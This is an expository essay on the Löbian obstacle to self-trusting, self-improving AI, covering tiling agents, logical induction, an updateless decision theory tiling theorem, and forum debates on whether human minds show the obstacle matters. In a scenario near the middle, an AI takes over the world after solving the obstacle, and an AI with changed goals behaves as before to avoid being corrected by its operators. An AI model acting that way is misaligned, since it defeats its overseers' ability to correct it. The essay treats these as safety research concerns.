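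Successors are harder to handle than assistants. If a successor acts on a proof that its action is assertibly good, its parent can conclude only that the action is "assertibly assertibly" good, since there is no general way to remove a layer. Limiting the number of layers brings back descending trust, because each parent must accept one more layer than its successor. Without a limit, the parent would have to act on the claim that some number of layers is enough, without knowing which number, and Weaver's theorem applies only when the number is fixed.

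The same difficulty arises in the logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) identified the assumptions that produce Löb's theorem for beliefs. The agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, it believes whatever the logic proves, and it believes whatever follows from its beliefs by modus ponens. It also has positive introspection, so if it believes something, it believes that it believes it. These assumptions don't produce a contradiction by themselves, since provability in PA has the same properties and PA is consistent. But if the logic also includes the principle that the agent never believes a contradiction, the agent believes this about itself, and by Löb's theorem it then believes a contradiction.

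KD45, perhaps the most common logic of belief, fails in this way, as do the standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5. Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, "Reasonable" and "Supported" Löb-safe logic. He thinks any human-like agent must be able to consider self-referential sentences, and he wants to keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, so positive introspection is the natural assumption to relax. The drawback is that an agent can then believe something without believing that it does.

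Relaxing positive introspection isn't enough to make a logic of knowledge safe. Suppose a sentence says "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it, which proves the sentence. But an agent that knows whatever the logic proves would then know it. This is the knower paradox, and it doesn't use positive introspection, so a safe logic of knowledge has to restrict something else too. Even a completely safe logic would only describe what an agent knows and believes. Without an account of goals or of how to approve a successor, it would neither make a system more capable nor support a guarantee about what the system will do.

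### A checker that stays fixed

An agent that keeps the same verifier never has to decide whether to trust a new proof checker. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has a suggester that finds proofs and a verifier that checks them, and it does at least as well as its fallback with any suggester. It can therefore replace its suggester any number of times, perhaps with one that finds proofs a thousand times faster, without proving anything about the new one. As long as the verifier stays the same, the designers' belief in T gives them the same reason to trust every version.

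This could allow a large gain in capability, because the hard part of reasoning is usually finding good ideas and the proofs that support them, and the agent can improve at that without limit. It also supports a guarantee about whatever the verifier checks. Checking a proof takes modest computation, though the suggester may need a lot to find one.

The drawback is that the system cannot improve its own standards of proof. If T is PA, the system will never accept that the player wins the hydra game against hydras of every height, however good its suggester becomes. In mathematics, the designers can limit this drawback by choosing ZFC at the start. It is more serious when the system deals with the physical world, because the axioms describe the hardware and the environment as the designers understood them. If the designers were wrong about the physics, the verifier will keep checking proofs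 against the wrong physics. They could let the system revise those axioms in response to evidence, but then it could never improve its rules for weighing evidence.

A fixed verifier also protects only the machine that contains it. To build another machine with a copy of the verifier, the first machine must prove that the new one's actions will turn out well, which requires the soundness schema. Designers could give the first machine standing permission to build copies, but they would have to decide in advance what counts as a copy.

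The commenter who suggested a "fixed meta level" to Demski thought that current deep learning belongs in this general class, because some level of the system stays fixed while the rest learns. That level is the training algorithm, which allows the model to become very capable but does not provide the guarantee, because it does not verify proofs about the model.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

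Agents that reason with probabilities face a related question: what should an agent believe about its own beliefs? Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz gave one answer in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They wanted a way to assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities, that satisfies a reflection principle. For every statement φ and all rational numbers a and b,

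if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, then the system is certain that it does.

A sentence similar to the liar paradox shows why the principle cannot give a system exact knowledge of its own probabilities. Let L be the sentence "the probability of L is less than one half". If Pr(L) were less than one half, the system would be certain of that, so it would be certain of L, and Pr(L) would be 1. If Pr(L) were more than one half, the system would be certain that L is false, and Pr(L) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so Pr(L) must be exactly one half. The system can be certain that Pr(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around one half, but it cannot rule out that Pr(L) is slightly below one half, and this uncertainty prevents the contradiction.

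Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment exists but gave no way to calculate it, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. Fallenstein found in 2014 that the system also suffers from a version of the procrastination paradox. The proof shows that a reasoner can know its own beliefs almost completely without contradiction, which made a probabilistic route to a guarantee look worth pursuing. But it does not provide that guarantee, and nobody could use it to build a more capable system.

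*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, replaced this ideal with an algorithm. A common argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that they would accept even though it guarantees a loss. But avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, as Demski and colleagues explain, and no real reasoner does. A logical inductor assigns prices to mathematical statements, like a betting market, and revises them every day. These prices only have to prevent any trader that runs in a reasonable amount of time from making unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

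The paper's self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes today about what it will believe later. It states that

𝔼ₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind(Prₘ(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ[ Ind(Prₘ(φₙ) > pₙ) ].

- 𝔼ₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and m is a later day, which depends on n.
- φₙ is the statement under consideration on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
- Prₘ(φₙ) is the probability that the inductor will give the statement on day m, and pₙ is any chosen threshold.
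- Ind is a soft test of whether that probability exceeds the threshold. It is 0 at the threshold or below, and rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above it.
- ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

Roughly, the inductor's probability for a statement today, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is at least 90%. This holds even though the inductor doesn't yet have the information it will gain in between. If the conditional probability were regularly lower, a trader could buy bets on such statements today, in the cases where the price was going to rise, and sell them later at a profit. The soft test handles sentences like L, for which no exact threshold would work.

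Unlike the proof-based agent, a logical inductor can therefore defer to its own later, better-informed opinion. The algorithm needs only finite computation each day, so an ordinary computer could run it in principle, but it is far too slow to be useful. The theorem applies only in the long run and gives no date by which the error will be small. It also covers only the inductor's own future beliefs, not those of a successor with a different design. An agent could have excellent reason to trust its later opinions about mathematics and still have no assurance about its later goals.

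### Why Demski left the Löbian approach

Demski wants results about agents that make choices, and he gave several reasons for taking a probabilistic approach. He told a commenter on his call for collaborators that probabilistic tiling results looked strong enough for this, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions" than the Löbian ones. He also thought that maximising expected value described how agents behave better than acting on proofs did. He considered it a mistake to try to prove every action safe. He would rather prove that the whole system has certain safety properties and that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, then examine what happens when the assumptions are not quite true. He is still interested in using Löb-like arguments to explain how agents can cooperate.

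MIRI researchers had already developed a probabilistic approach using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including its own. Agents with a reflective oracle can reason about themselves without contradiction. They can also foresee everything a successor will do, which makes trusting it trivial. Demski regards this as a form of prophecy that our universe does not seem to allow. It assumes at least unlimited computation, and foreseeing the successor's particular actions violates the Vingean principle.

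He and his co-authors started from updateless decision theory (UDT), and a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. An agent that always decides on its latest information would refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, which means its decision rule does not tile.

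An updateless agent instead takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself.

### The 2025 tiling theorem

Demski and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, their paper (cited in later work as DHR25) was the first to publish a tiling theorem for UDT. They model an agent as a policy, which assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning that they force the policy to give a particular response to some other observation.

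One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once, and its tiling theorem is almost immediate. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without it. If the world is fair, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think, the two policies do equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But no realistic agent could work out all its future responses in advance, and an agent that did would have no later decisions to trust.

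The more interesting theorem is about UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and get $5 instead of $10. This agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem's five assumptions have to exclude such cases.

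- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force further self-modifications.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Forcing oneself to do something later is worth the same as only pretending to do so and then doing it anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent considers its present and later choices as a pair. Its estimate of what it will get if its later self makes the best choice, whatever that is, must be at least as high as if it knew which choice that was.
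- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that its best later action, considered alone, is also the best as part of such a pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.

Given these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If u is the agent's utility, then for every self-modifying action s,

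𝔼(u | s) ≤ the largest value of 𝔼(u | a) among ordinary actions a.

By fairness, the agent values modifying itself the same as pretending to do so and then taking the action the modification would have forced. This is worth no more than the best available pair of present and later actions. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can replace the later action in that pair with "whatever turns out to be best", which by Action Coordination is whatever UDT 1.0 would choose by itself. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so it can drop the condition that its later action is UDT 1.0's choice. Modifying itself is therefore worth no more than its best ordinary action now.

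The agent thus trusts its later self because it knows how that self decides, without foreseeing the decision. A proof-based agent cannot reason this way about a successor as strong as itself. In a system that met the assumptions, the result would support a guarantee about goals, since a change of goals matters only through the actions it leads to. But the guarantee is weak, because an agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may still be indifferent, and the theorem does not rule out modification in that case.

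The theorem does not help with capability. Its agent already maximises expected utility without error, so a faster or cleverer version could not make better decisions. The model therefore leaves out the reason an AI would rewrite itself, which is to make better decisions.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. They describe the limits on self-modification as severe, and they need the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, which raises the difficulties that Christiano and his co-authors dealt with. Their sharpest criticism is of Faith in Joint Argmax, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent has to value its later choice as accurately as if it could predict it, which nearly violates the Vingean principle.

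They hope to replace this ideal agent with one based on logical induction. The first difficulty is that an updateless agent follows its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. They want an agent that acts on its later beliefs unless it has a good reason to ignore them, but they have only conjectures about how to build one. Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* counts the need to supply starting beliefs as a real drawback of UDT. He thinks the drawback could be especially serious when humans and AIs describe the world in different terms, as they may when one has to decide whether to trust the other.

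### Doing without perfect foresight

Ed, a mathematics PhD student who works on alignment, tried to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 note on a personal website. Ed first lets the agent underestimate what its later choice will achieve by up to some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once and the later steps do not enlarge the error, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε.

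The next step is to shrink the error by having the agent face similar decisions many times and test hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended pair of actions and a predicted reward. Ed argues that the average error over all rounds so far then tends to zero, as does the agent's average preference for self-modification. The note treats Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure in a similar way, so the agent no longer needs to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

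An agent can keep making serious errors forever even though its average error tends to zero, for example if it makes them only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. This is acceptable if an error in one round doesn't affect later rounds, but much less reassuring if the agent might rewrite its goals in one of those rounds, since every later version would inherit the change.

The argument also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choice in another. A numerical example in the note shows what can go wrong when this assumption fails. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B now, and between X and Y in another situation.

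| | With X | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But if choosing A is a sign that the agent will choose Y, and choosing B is a sign that it will choose X, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B. It is awkward to assume that an updateless agent's choices are independent, because they all come from the same procedure and may well be evidence about one another.

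Ed offers two ways to do without independence. The agent can settle for a restricted set of situations, though it may then miss the best overall outcome. Or it can commit to exploring by trying every pair of actions infinitely often but less and less frequently. It can do this without any irreversible self-modification by trying the equivalent pair of ordinary actions, but those can be irreversible too. An agent that must try everything will eventually try actions that destroy it or harm someone else, so the method suits a safe simulation better than a powerful AI in the world.

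The note keeps the original limit on self-modification and assumes that the agent and its modified version share one logical inductor. Ed leaves open what happens when a successor has its own inductor, as it would if an AI built a separate successor. Demski is now studying a similar question. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a research training programme's page introducing him as a mentor, describes a project with two inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of an AI. The project's aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

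## The argument from evolution and human minds

People made plans, trusted themselves to carry them out and learned new ways of thinking long before Löb's theorem was known. If evolution could produce human minds without overcoming the Löbian obstacle, engineers might be able to build an equally capable AI without overcoming it. Fallenstein made this argument to Dai in the *Tiling Agents* thread, and most of their exchange was about how much follows from it.

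### Dai's argument from planning

Fallenstein's first answer to Dai started from the fact that "evolution kludged up us", meaning that natural selection put human minds together out of makeshift parts. Fallenstein then wrote that there is "no strong reason to think" that AI projects with an incomplete understanding of the problem will arrive at a capable AI in the same way. The argument works only if there is no strong reason to think they won't. Dai replied that he had trouble following the logic, and Fallenstein apologised for writing too quickly.

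In the same reply Dai set out his own argument, which goes roughly like this.

1. To plan, an agent has to predict its own later actions, because those actions are the later steps of the plan.
2. An AI stopped by the obstacle cannot rule out that its future self will do something crazy, so it cannot plan. (This is the trouble with the agent that could not justify staying switched on.)
3. Any project that sets off an intelligence explosion must have built an AI that can plan, so it must have solved this problem somehow.
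4. A successor is much like a future self, so the same solution should work for self-modification.

If all four steps hold, the capability claim is true. Safety researchers would also have little reason to work on the obstacle, because any AI powerful enough to be dangerous would already contain the solution.

Fallenstein accepted that evolution had to solve the planning problem but rejected step 4, arguing that evolution did not have to solve it "with extremely high reliability". An AI would need that reliability to keep its goals while rewriting itself a great many times.

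Someone who carries out 95% of their plans is a good planner, and other people will rely on them. But an AI with a 95% chance of keeping its goals through each rewrite would have less than a 1% chance of still having them after a hundred rewrites.

Mistakes in planning are also easier to recover from than mistakes in self-modification. A traveller who oversleeps and misses a train still wants to get to the meeting and takes the next one, but if a rewrite changes an AI's goals, the new version has no reason to change them back. Even a long plan such as a career, which involves thousands of later decisions, doesn't need high reliability as long as the person making those decisions still wants roughly the same things and can make up for the bad ones. This answers a reply Dai might have made, that long plans need high reliability too.

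Fallenstein concluded that even someone who fully understood how evolution solved the planning problem would probably be far from a theory that a self-improving AI could safely use. A project could therefore match evolution's solution without having such a theory.

Humans therefore show that a mind can plan at a human level without being able to preserve its goals through a long series of rewrites. This is good evidence against step 4, but it doesn't refute the capability claim. Human minds show that such minds are possible, but evolution took an extremely long time to produce them, so engineers may still find them hard to build. The capability claim is also about AI that improves itself far beyond the human level, and people have never done anything similar.

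One could also object that evolution did solve the problem and nobody has worked out how. People do seem to trust their own future reasoning, often for good reasons. In a later online discussion, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the work on probabilities about one's own probabilities, said that researchers had no formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He was optimistic that a natural framework for human reasoning exists. If he is right, human self-trust may rest on something mathematicians could write down and build into a machine. But no human mind has undergone the very large number of self-modifications that a solution in Fallenstein's sense has to survive.

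### An AI that operators keep repairing

Fallenstein then described how an AI might get from human to superhuman ability even if the obstacle does limit self-improvement. Suppose an AI without a solution cannot go through millions of rewrites "without running out of steam", which Fallenstein thought rather unlikely, because each rewrite carries an independent chance of making it wirehead. A wireheading AI gives itself its reward signal directly and stops doing the work the signal was meant to reward.

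In one scenario, a project builds an AI that plans about as well as people do but has no solution to the Löbian obstacle. The AI starts rewriting itself, and every 50,000 rewrites or so its human operators undo any wireheading. Eventually the AI, which is as able as its designers, solves the obstacle. It then no longer needs the operators, goes through a billion more rewrites and takes over the world.

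Fallenstein gave no failure rate, but if each rewrite had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the AI, its chance of getting through 50,000 rewrites intact would be 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%. If nobody repaired it, its chance of getting through a million would be about 1 in 22,000.

The result is very different if the operators save a copy of the AI at every check and go back to the last good copy whenever they find that the AI has broken. A stretch of 50,000 rewrites between checks succeeds 61% of the time, so it takes about 1.65 attempts on average. The project therefore has to perform about 1.65 million rewrites to make a million rewrites' worth of progress, which would slow it down but hardly stop it.

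The operators do have to check often enough. If they checked only every 500,000 rewrites, fewer than 1% of stretches would succeed, and completing one would take about 148 attempts on average. If the failure rate were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, they would have to check every 50 rewrites to return to a 39% chance of breakage. Checking that often by hand would be tedious, but a program could do most of it because a machine that has stopped working is easy to detect.

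Restoring a saved copy also helps only if the breakages happen by chance. If a particular improvement breaks the AI every time, the operators have to find a way around it, and they may not understand the AI well enough to do so.

Someone defending the capability claim could point out that the AI in this story finds a solution before it becomes superhuman. The story therefore shows only that people would not have to find the solution first, not that an AI could become superhuman without one. The arithmetic suggests a slightly stronger conclusion, since the operators could keep making repairs even if the AI never found a solution. How long this would work depends on whether they could still repair a machine much more intelligent than they are.

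### When the damage is to the AI's goals

In the story, safety depends on the goals the AI has when it solves the obstacle, because from then on it can preserve those goals through any number of rewrites. Fallenstein therefore considered the obstacle a barrier to safe AI even in a scenario where it was no barrier to capable AI.

The essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a similar process as the default course of an intelligence explosion. Researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes improve it on the whole, but some may shift its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its rewrites, and "its values freeze (forever)". In the essay's preferred alternative, the AI never makes a change that might alter its values, from the first rewrite onwards.

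Wireheading is easy for Fallenstein's operators to detect, because the AI stops making progress. Damage to goals could be much harder to detect. Suppose that each rewrite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the AI's goals, that the changed AI works as well as before, and that nobody notices. The operators have no reason to go back to an earlier copy, so every change stays. The chance that the original goals survive then depends on how soon the AI finds a solution.

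| Rewrites before the AI finds a solution | Chance that its original goals survive until then |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 61% |
| 500,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

The failure rate is the same as before, but it no longer affects capability. The AI in the table never has to repeat rewrites, so it becomes superhuman sooner than the one that kept wireheading. Developers who cared only about capability would think the project was going well.

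Better inspection would help. If the operators caught and reversed 90% of the changes to the AI's goals, the chance of an unnoticed change would fall to one in a million per rewrite, and the original goals would have a 61% chance of surviving 500,000 rewrites. If they caught 99%, the chance of survival would be 95%. But these figures assume the changes stay equally easy to catch. An AI that can plan as well as a person, and whose goals have changed, has a reason to behave as it did before for as long as the operators could change it back, and it will get better at this as it becomes more capable.

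Fallenstein's scenario uses invented failure rates and does not show that a bad outcome is inevitable. An AI that solved the obstacle after 10,000 rewrites would probably still have its original goals, but its operators could not tell whether they had been lucky. The scenario is therefore better evidence that a solution is needed to guarantee safety than that one is needed for a safe outcome. It also assumes that the AI started with good goals, which Fallenstein did not expect from researchers who only partly understood what they were building.

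### Letting a first safe AI solve the problem

Fallenstein's premises were that humans have no built-in solution to the obstacle and that they could build a friendly AI that has one. Dai replied that, if so, an intelligence without a solution can create another that shares its values and has one, and people could leave the problem for the first friendly AI to solve when it designs the next generation.

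Fallenstein replied "Yup" to the premises, and gave two reasons for doubting the plan.

#### Research time

Suppose that solving the obstacle would take people years of research in which each step depends on the one before, so that hiring more researchers would not speed it up much. Suppose also that a solution is much easier to design into an AI from the start than to add later. If the first AI is no better at research than its designers, it will need years as well, and leaving the problem to it will have gained them little. Leaving the problem to the AI helps only if it is much better than its designers at designing AI before it first rewrites itself. Fallenstein thought this unlikely, because an AI that was only as good as its designers, or not even that good, would probably be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

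This argument wrongly assumes that equal ability means equal speed. Serial research is slow partly because people think slowly, and a computer program may think faster. An AI that was no better at research than its designers but worked a hundred times faster would finish five years of serial research in about 18 days.

The AI also does not have to do all the work. A sceptical commenter in the thread, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Jonah, suggested that people could build an AI less capable than themselves and work with it to design a friendly AI that would be free to modify itself. The collaboration would be worthwhile even if it saved only a third of the time. AI now helps with alignment research, so the idea is less hypothetical than it was in 2013.

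Fallenstein's argument also seems to assume that the AI will start rewriting itself as soon as it can. Its designers could instead have it work on the obstacle first, and let it rewrite itself only when they were satisfied with the answer. They would have to wait as long as the research took, and waiting would do little good if someone else with a similar AI didn't. But these are problems of human restraint, and they would remain if people did the research themselves.

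The premise about adding a solution later has some support. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), recorded by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, one participant expected the fastest route to human-level AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, very different from an architecture built from the ground up with safety in mind. Adding a carefully designed theory of self-trust to such a patchwork could well be harder than starting again.

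But the first AI could start again too. Dai proposed that it design a next generation rather than repair itself, which puts it in the same position as a human team. Fallenstein considered one version of this, in which people keep improving the first AI until it is superintelligent and then ask it to write a successor from scratch. Fallenstein objected only that this did not seem likely to take less work than solving the problem beforehand.

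The participant's expectation creates a different problem for Dai, whose plan needs a first AI that is already safe. If the fastest route leads to a patchwork that nobody designed for safety, the first AI may not be safe.

#### Designs that the plan rules out

Fallenstein also answered that Dai's plan would prevent the designers of the first AI from having it use mathematical logic in a straightforward way to reason about possible successors. This would rule out a large part of the designs that Fallenstein would naturally consider. Humans show that some other kind of reasoning is possible in principle, but copying human reasoning did not seem to Fallenstein to be the easiest way to build a safe AI.

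Descending trust allows only a limited number of rewrites, but Dai's plan may need only one. A first AI can approve its successor if it uses a formal system one step stronger than the successor's. If the successor has a working solution to the Löbian obstacle, it can approve later generations without moving to still weaker systems. So the first AI could use formal logic for the one decision the plan requires, provided someone had found a form of the solution that formal logic could handle.

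Logic would also remain useful for checking particular programs. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, observed to Fallenstein in a separate online discussion that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can do so for every possible program. An AI could choose rewrites that were easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that a new decision procedure might allow. A computer can search a finite list completely.

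Fallenstein answered that this works only when the agent can examine in detail what its successor will do. Nobody can analyse the millionth version of an AI that way before building the first, because the 999,999th version will design it on principles nobody yet understands. People would instead have to argue that each version is safe because a safe version built it. The first AI, which is not much cleverer than they are, would have to argue the same way. Löb's theorem blocks that kind of argument but not Steinhardt's.

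Both seem right about different cases. Steinhardt's methods might suit an AI that made a few modest changes to itself while it worked on the obstacle, but they would not suit one that was about to create a far more intelligent successor and leave all further rewrites to it.

#### What the plan would require

Fallenstein's two answers give reasons to think that it would be easier for people to solve the problem first, or that doing so would leave a wider choice of designs, but they don't show that people must. Fallenstein originally said that a solution looked probably necessary for reaching AI safety at all. After this exchange, the remaining claim is that a person or an AI has to find a solution before an AI begins a long series of unsupervised rewrites.

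Dai's plan has an advantage here because the first AI needs its good goals to last only as long as the research takes, rather than through a billion rewrites. If it does not rewrite itself in the meantime, the obstacle does not threaten those goals.

People would still have to decide whether to accept the AI's solution. A computer can check a mathematical proof, however clever its author, but not whether the formal goal in the theorem is what people actually want. An AI whose goals were slightly wrong could produce a flawless method for preserving goals and use it to preserve its own. This would be the repair scenario again, except that the AI's goals would already be wrong before its first rewrite.

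Dai doubted whether people could do any better. His rejoinder mentions his most recent post, probably *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. That post quotes Carl Shulman, who expected a small, careful team to adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai was less hopeful, observing that philosophers have solved virtually none of their significant problems so fully that they agree nothing more needs saying. If designing a safe AI depends on solving such problems, a human team may have no better claim to have solved them than an AI would.

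Fallenstein agreed that it seemed dangerous to rely on a team to get many philosophical questions right, and thought a friendly AI should probably have some way of working on them itself. But Fallenstein still wanted people to work on them, because their understanding would reduce the chance of a bad mistake even if the AI did most of the philosophy. The same reasoning applies to the Löbian obstacle, since people who have studied it for years will be better at judging an AI's solution, even if they never find one themselves.

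### Do people keep their goals when they change?

Fallenstein used human minds as evidence against the capability claim only, but others in the thread thought human minds were evidence against the safety claim too. Jonah argued that people modify themselves in small ways all the time without serious trouble. Their goals change, but not drastically, and people who are determined to keep their goals can usually stay close to them. He asked why an AI should be different.

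Yudkowsky replied that humans "don't make billions of sequential self-modifications", so their example does not show that human-quality reasoning is good enough for making that many. Jonah asked why an AI would need to make billions when humans don't. In the same comment, he asked why the draft's formal model should resemble a real AI, and Yudkowsky's next reply addressed only that second question.

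If an AI needed only a few hundred rewrites to become superhuman, each could be much riskier without making the AI likely to lose its goals, and people could inspect each one. But people make shallower changes to themselves than a self-improving AI would, as well as fewer.

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Fallenstein for MIRI, used himself as an example. His switch from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism greatly changed how he handled evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's core algorithms stayed the same, including the one its dopamine system uses to learn from rewards. He also pointed out that people's goals and values change fairly often, even though people modify themselves so little.

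Fallenstein added that these changes in values are small compared with what a change of architecture could produce. Committed environmentalists may come to think that environmentalism is fundamentally misguided, but they do not become "triangularists", who believe that everyone has a moral duty to make all everyday tools triangular. Fallenstein thought a self-improving AI would probably make far more fundamental changes to its design than evolution has made to human brains in the last five million years, and those were enough to turn the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees into a human.

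This considerably weakens Jonah's comparison. Someone who takes up meditation or learns statistics changes what they know and how they behave, but the parts of the brain that make them care about food, friends and children stay much the same. People may keep their goals because they cannot alter those parts, not because they are good at judging which changes are safe.

Another commenter offered two cases that seem to avoid this problem. In the first, a person uses a computer to forecast the weather and keeps improving the computer. If the person and the computer count as one system, it modifies itself without ever running into Löb's theorem. In the second, a person adopts a new habit of thought, such as explicitly updating their beliefs by the rules of probability, after convincing themselves that it would be an improvement.

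Both cases show that a system can improve its abilities without formal proof, which counts against the capability claim. They are weaker evidence about goals. The forecaster judges each new version of the computer by the accuracy of its forecasts. The wish for accurate forecasts is in the forecaster's brain, which the upgrades do not change, so in that respect the brain serves as a fixed verifier.

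The same commenter was replying to a participant, apparently Yudkowsky, who wanted to restrict "self-modification" to cases where a mind deliberately edits its own low-level algorithms. That participant wrote that humans who looked at their own source code would not notice a Löbian obstacle because they would say "What?" People do not know exactly when they will believe something, or what would happen if they started editing individual neural circuits. On this view, people have not overcome the obstacle because they have never been in a position to encounter it.

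In a further reply, a participant in the thread compared the argument from evolution with an argument against formal logic. Evolution also produced people who reason well without a formal system of deduction, but that would have been a poor reason not to develop one. The commenter who had raised the weather case thought the comparison was unfair, having claimed only that AI developers would overcome the obstacle in the ordinary course of their work if they needed to, not that studying it was useless. The participant who made the comparison then described a different worry, that powerful AI may be possible without any good framework for understanding its behaviour, and that people may build it anyway. Both this worry and the commenter's claim are consistent with the view that an AI can become capable without a solution.

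In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser asked about an imaginary John Doe, who feels that he could modify himself many times and keep his goals intact if he had enough time and computing power to think about each change. Fallenstein thought it fairly likely that John was wrong, and suspected that a human who could succeed would do it by proving theorems about each change and having a computer check the proofs.

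Steinhardt had asked why an AI should have trouble predicting its own behaviour when humans manage it well enough. Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment in which a complete computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would stop working or end up with very different values, unless it thought hard about how confident it had to be in each change. In that case, it would find that ordinary reasoning could not make it that confident, and it would give up long before making a billion changes. Fallenstein promised to take the obstacle less seriously if Steinhardt could make a convincing case that the emulation would succeed.

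Steinhardt thought their disagreement lay elsewhere. He objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, that human reasoning does not seem to come close to running into the theorem, and that the concrete examples he knew from his own work on AI and program verification counted against this case. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning should not run into the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning could make an AI confident enough in its rewrites of itself.

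Nobody has emulated a human brain, so neither of them could test the prediction. It depends heavily on how many changes the emulation makes to itself. An emulation that needed a hundred changes could spend a year thinking about each one and keep an unmodified copy of itself to judge the results. If each change carried a one in ten thousand chance of losing its values, the total risk would be about 1%. With a billion changes at the same risk per change, it would almost certainly lose its values.

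## How reliable each rewrite must be for goals to survive

Fallenstein's prediction about the brain emulation depends on how many changes it makes to itself and how likely each change is to damage its values. Suppose that every rewrite of an AI has the same probability p of changing its goals, and that these risks are independent. The chance that the original goals survive n rewrites is then

(1 − p)^n.

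If each rewrite has the same chance p of corrupting an AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites shrinks towards zero as n grows, even if p is very small. This is the main argument for the claim that safe AI requires solving the Löbian obstacle. Two further steps connect it to the obstacle: only something like formal proof can make p small enough, and an AI that wants such proofs about smarter successors has to trust its own proof system.

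### How small the risk has to be

Suppose designers want a 99% chance that the goals survive. If there are a billion rewrites, each can have at most about a 1 in 100 billion chance of losing the goals, which is the figure Fallenstein gave MIRI. If a rewrite instead means a new generation of model, and there are 20 of them, the limit is about 1 in 2,000.

| Number of rewrites | Highest risk per rewrite for a 99% chance of survival | Highest risk per rewrite for a 50% chance of survival |
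|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 29 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |

When there are many rewrites, designers who would settle for a 50% chance that the goals survive can accept a risk per rewrite roughly 70 times higher. Cutting the number of rewrites from a billion to 20 lets them accept a risk per rewrite 50 million times higher. The number of rewrites therefore matters much more than how cautious the designers are.

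The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same. A commenter in the *Tiling Agents* thread, apparently Jonah, pointed out that it could fall. If the risks at successive stages are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is less than 2%. A slower fall can be enough too. Suppose the first rewrite has a risk of 0.5% and each later rewrite has half the risk of the one before. The total risk cannot exceed

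0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 1%,

however many rewrites there are. This holds whether or not the risks are independent, because the chance that at least one failure happens is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

Halving the risk with each rewrite is demanding, though. By the 30th rewrite, the risk has to be below 1 in 100 billion. But the AI doesn't need to be that reliable until its 30th version, which may be much better at checking its work than the people who built the first version were at checking theirs.

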